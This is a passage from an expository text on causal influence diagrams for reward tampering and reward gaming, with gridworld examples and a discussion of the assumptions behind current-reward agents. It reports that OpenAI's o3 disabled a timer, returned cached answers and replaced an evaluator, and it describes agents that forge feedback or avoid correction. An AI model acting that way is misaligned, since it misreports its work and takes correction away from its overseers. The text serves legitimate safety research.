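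The 2021 model does score predicted belief states, but B₃¹ is the belief that the agent's *present* model would produce from the evidence at step 3. The agent therefore gains nothing by corrupting the model its successor will use. It can still gain by controlling the evidence, as the low threshold shows.

### Rewards computed from the whole history

The belief state contains nothing that the agent's model couldn't work out from its past actions and observations. Hibbard makes a similar point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014): a utility function based on a learned model must be a function of the entire history, because the model is. A modeler can therefore remove the belief node and let the reward depend on the history directly:

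R_t = R(O₁, A₁, …, O_t; Θᴿ_t)

In the example with the taped picture, the reward function would give a reward of 0.1 for the history "taped the lens, then saw a diamond" and 1 for "pushed the diamond, then saw a diamond". The agent would behave just as it does with an accurate belief. The tampering path remains, now as A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, and the arrow A₁ → R₂ takes the place of A₁ → B₂¹. Because the reward process contains no predictive model, the agent also has no reason to preserve one for the sake of how its rewards are computed.

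The drawback is that the designers have to build the inference into the reward function themselves. Suppose the agent has four possible moves and sees four tiles, each of which can appear empty or show a rock or a diamond. There are then 81 possible images, and after ten steps there are up to 324¹⁰ histories (more than 10²⁵), whereas a belief about one diamond is still a single probability.

Access to the history doesn't guarantee that a reward function will use it well. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter defined reward functions over whole histories of actions and observations, but concluded that they had only very partially addressed the corruption of observations. They considered this harder to deal with than corruption of the reward function because it happens earlier in the causal chain, in a part the agent can't observe. On this point, the 2021 paper proves only that if some deterministic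 policy reliably performs the task, at least one history-based reward function avoids input tampering. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to show whether such functions are easier to design or train than belief-based ones, and suggest that the best reward functions may use both the history and the belief state.

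## Missing arrows and merged nodes

Every conclusion that an agent lacks a motive depends on arrows the modeler left out. As *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a causal diagram doesn't specify the formulas behind its arrows, so leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing one. How much of the world each node represents affects which arrows the modeler can leave out.

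### Three absent arrows

An agent that scores plans with its current reward function has reason only to preserve that function if it considers time-inconsistency, and no reason to influence it if it ignores time-inconsistency. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues based both conclusions on three assumptions:

- The reward function is *private*, meaning that it does not directly affect the state.
- It is *uninformative* about state transitions. Once the agent knows the current state and its action, the reward functions so far don't help it predict the next state.
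- It is *state-based*. When the initial reward function scores step 3, the score depends on the board S₃ and not on the reward parameter Θᴿ₃.

Privacy fails if anyone else can read the reward function. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Suppose the weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, the goal area is empty and a diamond is one push away from it. A neighboring robot has five diamonds and a rock. After the agent's first move, the robot reads the agent's weights and delivers all six objects to the goal area only if the rock weight is +1, because it wants its rock left there.

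An agent that pushes the diamond in and then waits scores 1 + 1 = 2 by its initial weights. If it flips the rock weight first and then pushes the diamond in, the board at step 3 has six diamonds and one rock, so the score is 0 + 5 = 5. With the same moves but the original weights, the robot would stay away and the score would be 0 + 1 = 1. The extra 4 comes through a path that bypasses the agent's second move:

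A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → S₃ → R₃¹

An agent that ignores time-inconsistency also flips the weight, because the robot's response doesn't depend on who chooses the second move. Two of Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation, changing goals to save memory and changing them to deter opponents, also violate privacy.

The assumption about information fails if what the user wants, Θᴿ_*, also affects the board. Suppose the user is about to bring four diamonds, and the agent can get them into the goal area only if it waits on the correct side. A user who dislikes rocks comes from the left, away from the rock pile, and one who likes rocks comes from the right. The agent considers both equally likely. It can't reach any rocks in time, so the rock weight doesn't affect what it wants to do next.

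The agent can nevertheless gain by flipping the rock weight from −1 to +1. The user checks the weights only when something changes them. A user who dislikes rocks will change the weight back, and one who likes them will leave it. The agent can then read the weight and choose the correct side, which raises its expected score from 2 to 4.

The new arrow Θᴿ_* → S₃ gives the agent a new use for the path A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃¹, which previously gave it a reason only to preserve its reward function. The arrow creates no directed path from the agent's action, because the agent still can't change what the user wants. If an agent ignores time-inconsistency, it plans as if it won't read the new weights, so it scores both plans at 2 and has no reason to flip.

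A designer might break the third assumption by adding a penalty of 5 for every step at which the weights differ from the initial ones. On the board where the weights wrongly favor rocks and the goal area holds one rock, an agent that ignores time-inconsistency gives a score of 2 both to visiting the user and to leaving everything alone. With the penalty, visiting the user scores 2 − 10 = −8. The penalty was meant to discourage tampering, but it gives a previously indifferent agent a strong reason to avoid correction. The agent's first action affects its score through the paths A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂¹ and A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → Θᴿ₃ → R₃¹.

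A reward function could also return whatever score the later function gives. Scoring plans with the current function would then be the same as maximizing observed reward, and the agent would tamper like a standard agent.

| Arrow restored | "Preservation is the only goal" (agent considers time-inconsistency) | "No goal to influence the function" (agent ignores it) |
|---|---|---|
| Θᴿ₂ → S₃ (not private) | fails | fails |
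| Θᴿ_* → S₃ (informative) | fails | holds |
| Θᴿ₃ → R₃¹ (not state-based) | fails | fails |

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings may not fully satisfy these assumptions. They recommend judging case by case how far each assumption holds and what follows if it doesn't.

### The same assumptions for feedback

A direct-learning agent, whose reward depends on the user's preferences, needs similar assumptions about the feedback data D_t. The data must not affect the state or the reward directly, and the user's preferences must not affect how the state changes. Otherwise the agent may have an incentive to use the data for more than learning those preferences.

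If the user posts ratings publicly, the data are not private, and a supplier might read them and send more diamonds to highly rated agents. This creates the path A₁ → D₂ → S₃ → R₃. The agent could then gain by forging praise, even though it would learn nothing about what the user wants. An arrow D₂ → R₂ has a similar effect. A bonus for good ratings in the intended reward function gives the agent a reason to obtain them for their own sake, and a cost for bothering the user gives it a reason to ask fewer questions.

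Restoring the arrow from Θᴿ_* to the state does less harm. Every path from the data to reward still passes through the agent's later actions, so the agent still values the data only as information. But it may now want the user's answers because they help it predict events on the board, such as which side the diamonds will come from.

The counterfactual agent uses the reward function that a safe policy would have produced, and it relies on the three original assumptions. The only goal it could have for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

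### One board drawn three ways

The assumptions about privacy and state-based rewards make sense only if the reward function and the state are separate nodes. A modeler can also treat the weight tiles in the flipping gridworld as an ordinary feature of the board and include them in the state. A more detailed diagram can have separate nodes for the scoring code, the user's updates and the output signal, which is the number in the memory cell that the reward takes its value from.

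| What the agent does | Tiles inside the state | Separate reward parameter | Code, updates and signal apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| pushes the diamond in | A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | A₁ → S₂ → signal → R₂ |
| flips the rock weight | A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂ | A₁ → code → signal → R₂ |
| visits or avoids the user | A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂ | A₁ → update → code → signal → R₂ |
| overwrites the memory cell | A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂ | A₁ → signal → R₂ |

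All three drawings give the same observed rewards, so a standard agent chooses the same plan in each. For example, on the board with correct weights, flipping the rock weight and then pushing the diamond in earns 3, and pushing the diamond in and then removing the rock earns 1.

With the tiles inside the state, the diagram can't express tampering, and scoring plans with the current reward function no longer prevents it. There is only one reward function, which never changes and reads the weights from the board it is scoring. An agent that uses this function gives the flipping plan a score of 3 and flips the weight. With a separate parameter, the agent would score that plan at −1.

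The most detailed diagram puts flipping the weight and visiting the user on separate paths, while the diagram with Θᴿ₂ puts them on the same path. But a genuine correction, a forged update and a successful attempt to avoid correction all still work through the update node. Extra nodes show which mechanism the agent used, but the modeler still needs the intended-RF conditions to determine which uses are acceptable.

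### Merging and deleting

According to Everitt and Hutter, a modeler can simplify a diagram by merging two variables into one without breaking the causal structure, but deleting a variable that affects several others often breaks it.

Their example takes the alarm that a burglar or an earthquake can set off and adds two callers, a security company and a neighbor, who may both call when it sounds. Suppose that the alarm sounds after half of break-ins, and that each caller independently calls with probability 0.9 if it sounds and never otherwise. Each then has a 0.45 chance of calling after a break-in. But if the company has called, the alarm must have sounded, so the chance that the neighbor calls is 0.9.

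Without the alarm node, the diagram can't show why the calls are correlated. An arrow from the company to the neighbor would imply that paying the company to call raises the neighbor's chance of calling to 0.9, when it would stay at 0.45. An arrow in the other direction has the same fault.

Merging the alarm with the earthquake works. The new node records whether the alarm sounded and whether there was an earthquake. It takes all the arrows that entered or left either original node, and its probabilities are:

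P(alarm, earthquake | burglar) = P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) × P(earthquake)

The callers respond only to the alarm part of the node. The arrow from the burglar now enters a node that includes the earthquake, so the drawing no longer shows that burglars don't cause earthquakes, but the table still does.

The reward parameter often has the same role as the alarm. Suppose the weight tile works only half the time. On the board with one rock in the goal area, stepping on the tile and then pushing the diamond in gives rewards R₂ = 1 and R₃ = 2 if the tile works, and R₂ = −1 and R₃ = 0 if it doesn't. If the modeler deletes the parameter nodes, R₂ and R₃ are still correlated. An arrow R₂ → R₃ would wrongly imply that correcting R₂ by hand also corrects R₃.

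For the same reason, a modeler can safely remove the feedback node by summing over the user's possible answers if the answer affects only the next reward function, because the node then has a single child. If the agent also hears the answer before its next move, the answer affects both the reward function and that move, so the modeler should merge the node instead of removing it.

Merging nodes preserves every directed path in the detailed diagram, but it can also add misleading ones. Suppose the agent writes in a notebook that has no effect on reward, while the user's preferences affect reward but are fixed. If the modeler merges the notebook and the preferences into one node, a path runs from the agent's action through that node to the reward, although the agent can gain nothing by influencing either part.

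Merging nodes from different time steps can also create a cycle, which an influence diagram doesn't allow. The agent's second move depends on Θᴿ₂ and can affect Θᴿ₃. If the modeler merged both parameters into one "reward function" node, arrows would run in both directions between that node and the move.

### Joining two models

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, study the opposite operation, building a larger diagram from smaller ones. Two models join at the variables they share, called the *bridge*. In one example, a consumer decides how much to spend now and how much to save for a second period. Savings are the only bridge between the two periods, so the modeler can find the best second-period choice for each level of savings and then solve the first period.

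If the consumer forms habits, a single bridge variable is no longer enough. High spending in the first period makes the same spending less satisfying in the second, so past spending affects later utility even when savings are the same. Benthall and Lujan add the habit to the bridge. The second period can again be solved by itself, because the consumer observes both wealth and habit when choosing.

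A changeable reward function works like a habit. If the scoring rule is fixed, the board S₂ is enough to connect the first move with the second. If the first move can also flip a weight, the bridge needs Θᴿ₂ as well, and the agent must be able to read the weights when it makes its second move. (If the user can also correct the weights, the user's preferences may have to be part of the bridge too.)

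This makes the problem larger. Benthall and Lujan estimate that the number of cases to check grows with the number of second-stage policies times the number of bridge values, plus the number of first-stage policies. With 1,000 policies at each stage and 10 possible boards, that is 11,000 cases. Four possible settings of the weights raise the total to 41,000, still far fewer than the million pairs of policies a naive search would check. The method currently covers only a single agent, so it doesn't apply to current-reward-function agents whose later decisions serve different objectives.

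### Corruption in the state or in an object

The corrupt-reward Markov decision process that Everitt and colleagues introduced in 2017 resembles the drawing with the tiles inside the state, but adds a node for the true reward. Representing the flipping gridworld this way requires the state to include the rock weight's setting. When that weight is flipped, the corruption function turns a true reward of −1 into 1 if the goal area holds one rock, and 0 into 2 if it holds a rock and a diamond.

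This affects which assumptions look reasonable. The positive results in the 2017 paper depend on the assumptions that designers can guarantee some safe states, such as those where the agent is back in the lab, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. Suppose there are 100 possible boards, 60 of them with a rock in the goal area. Including the rock weight in the state doubles the number of states to 200, and 60 of these are corrupt. A limit of q = 10 would exclude the flip, even though the flip changes only one parameter in a diagram with Θᴿ.

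Some restriction like this is necessary because without one, every environment has a counterpart that looks the same to the agent but has the true rewards reversed. A policy that earns a true total of 7 over ten steps in one environment earns 3 in the other. Declaring some states safe rules out many of these pairs, much as leaving out an arrow rules out a way for the reward to go wrong.

The REALab simulator has more structure than the mathematical model behind it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the model's states have no internal structure, so the modeler has to decide in advance which feedback each state corrupts. For example, a supervisor who reads inaccurate news may approve of bad work, while their bank balance remains an accurate signal. In REALab, the simulated physics determines what happens when the agent pushes the objects that carry its feedback. The agent can also corrupt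 the measurements that the feedback is based on, because these pass through objects too.

Experiments in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), summarized by Kumar and colleagues, show how an agent's design affects which paths it uses. The agents could collect apples or move the blocks that stored their feedback. An agent that learned from the reward at each step ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent, which chose each action for its immediate advised value, mostly collected apples but picked up a block when an apple brought it next to one.

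REALab's objects also limit which tampering it can represent. Moving a block can add a constant to every later reward, but it can't raise the reward only when certain objects are present, as flipping the rock weight does. Kumar and colleagues argue that tampering with a function is no different from corrupting its output at every step if the observed feedback is identical. That may be true for a learning agent, but the two problems still need different repairs.

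The boundary between the feedback mechanism and the rest of the world can also be unclear. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that magnifies the text on a user's screen. This mostly affects the user's work, but it may also hide part of a satisfaction survey. If a modeler includes the screen in the state, the diagram needs an arrow from the state to the feedback to show this effect.

### Which features of an answer affect its reward

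Recent work on language models also splits nodes, usually to prevent reward gaming. A reward model that scores a chatbot's answers may learn to prefer long or flattering ones, and the chatbot can then exploit that preference. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward model's internal description of an answer into *causal factors*, which should determine the reward, and *non-causal factors*, such as length.

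The reward model computes the reward from the causal factors alone. During training, a second program learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal factors, and the system adjusts those factors to make those predictions fail. This design is meant to remove the path from the answer through its length to the reward. An agent that uses this path is gaming the reward model, because the agent doesn't change the model.

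Modelers can draw the same kind of reward model differently. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast two graphs in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. In the traditional graph, the answer causes its relevant content and its irrelevant features. In their own graph, the intention behind the prompt and irrelevant influences such as verbosity cause the answer.

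Their graph suits recovering the intention from finished answers. But if the answer is the agent's decision, the graph has no path from that decision to verbosity, so the path test would imply that the agent can't gain by making an answer longer. To analyze the incentive to write longer answers, the modeler has to draw length as an effect of the answer or make verbosity part of the decision.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a common cause can distort a reward model. A hidden variable raises both the quality and the length of an answer, but human preference depends only on quality. The reward model has only an imperfect measure of quality, so it also rewards length. This improves its predictions of preferences in the original data, but an agent can then get more reward by only making its answers longer. This mistake is similar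 to drawing an arrow from the security company to the neighbor.

Someone still has to decide which features are relevant. Lu and colleagues' method favors answers from which a program can recover the prompt. When the best answer is a safe refusal, it can look less relevant than a dangerous answer that follows the prompt closely. Lu and colleagues therefore turn off their adjustment when it favors the rejected answer by more than a set amount.

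### A program that changed its timer

Analysts can disagree about a real system, such as the one described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. In one test, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. A scoring program compared the output with a known correct answer and timed the program. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

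The effect on the timer fits the definition of input tampering. The scoring rule relies on the recorded time rising with the program's real running time. o3's change broke that dependence, so the path is A → Θᴼ → recorded time → score. But another analyst could count the timer as part of the scoring program and draw A → Θᴿ → score, which would make the change reward function tampering. Analysts using either diagram would agree that restoring the waiting step, and keeping o3 from changing it, would remove the advantage.

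Returning the stored answer is harder to classify, because the comparison ran as written and the output was correct. If the task was to produce a correct output, o3 exploited an oversight without altering the scorer, which is gaming. If the task was to compute the answer, a matching output no longer showed that the program had computed it, and an analyst might call this input tampering as well.

In a coding contest task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success, which clearly changed the scoring program. In other runs of the same task, agents tried to read answers that they wrongly believed were available. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but acknowledged that the classification was uncertain. The attempts couldn't affect the score because the actual system had no answers to read, so a node for the answers, and a path through it, would appear only in a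 diagram of what the agent believed.

According to METR, models receive no reward for their scores in its tests, so the score is also not a utility node in the usual sense. METR explains the cheating as something o3 learned during training, in similar environments where cheating earned reward. The diagram of the test shows how o3 could raise its score, but explaining why it was inclined to do so requires a second diagram, of the training process.

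METR's results also suggest that an information link matters. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in a set of tasks where o3 could see the entire scoring function as in another set. A modeler would draw that access as a dotted arrow from the scoring code to the decision. METR suggests the access as one possible reason for the difference, along with harder tasks and differences in the software around the model.

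### Labels chosen by the analyst

If two competent analysts can classify the same change differently, the diagram's verdict may seem only to reflect the labels they chose. The flipping gridworld supports this objection, since the same moves count as tampering in one diagram and not in another. Everitt and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on how the modeler interprets the environment. Kumar and colleagues likewise say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from failing to preserve the conditions the feedback mechanism needs.

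The usual reply is that the diagram makes these choices explicit. Two analysts who both call something "cheating" may not notice that they disagree. If one draws the timer as an input and the other draws it as part of the scorer, they can see where they differ. They can then ask the designers what they relied on, and often get an answer. They may also get one from the model. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, the answer was no in all ten trials, but for its hacks on some other tasks the answer was consistently yes.

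Some disagreements can also be tested by experiment. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested language models that wrote and ran machine-learning code. An agent could raise its reported score by changing the evaluation code or by using hidden test data during training. Scripted attackers with access to both the code and the data succeeded at both attacks in every run. Scoring with a protected copy of the evaluator stopped only the first attack, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the second. The attacks therefore use separate paths that need separate defenses, whatever an analyst calls them.

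The study's counts still depended on its labels. Agents without a scripted attack tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of the runs, but the study counted any edit to the main evaluation script as an attempt, so fixing a genuine bug there would also have counted. When a reported score differed from the trusted one without evidence of an altered evaluator or leaked data, Atinafu and Cohen labeled the result inconclusive. This happened in 11 of 240 runs in which the agent made no changes and the evaluator was unprotected, so treating every mismatch as tampering would have produced false positives.

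The objection is therefore strongest against the word "tampering" and much weaker against claims about what raises the score. The choice of nodes still matters in practice, because designers must decide what belongs to the current reward function before they can have an agent score its plans with it.

An influence diagram also shows the choice to include a node or arrow more clearly than the choice to omit one. An analyst can see the timer and dispute its label, but a missing arrow looks the same whether the modeler ruled it out or never considered it. For example, a modeler who has checked that no other robot can read the weights draws the same diagram as one who forgot about the neighboring robot.
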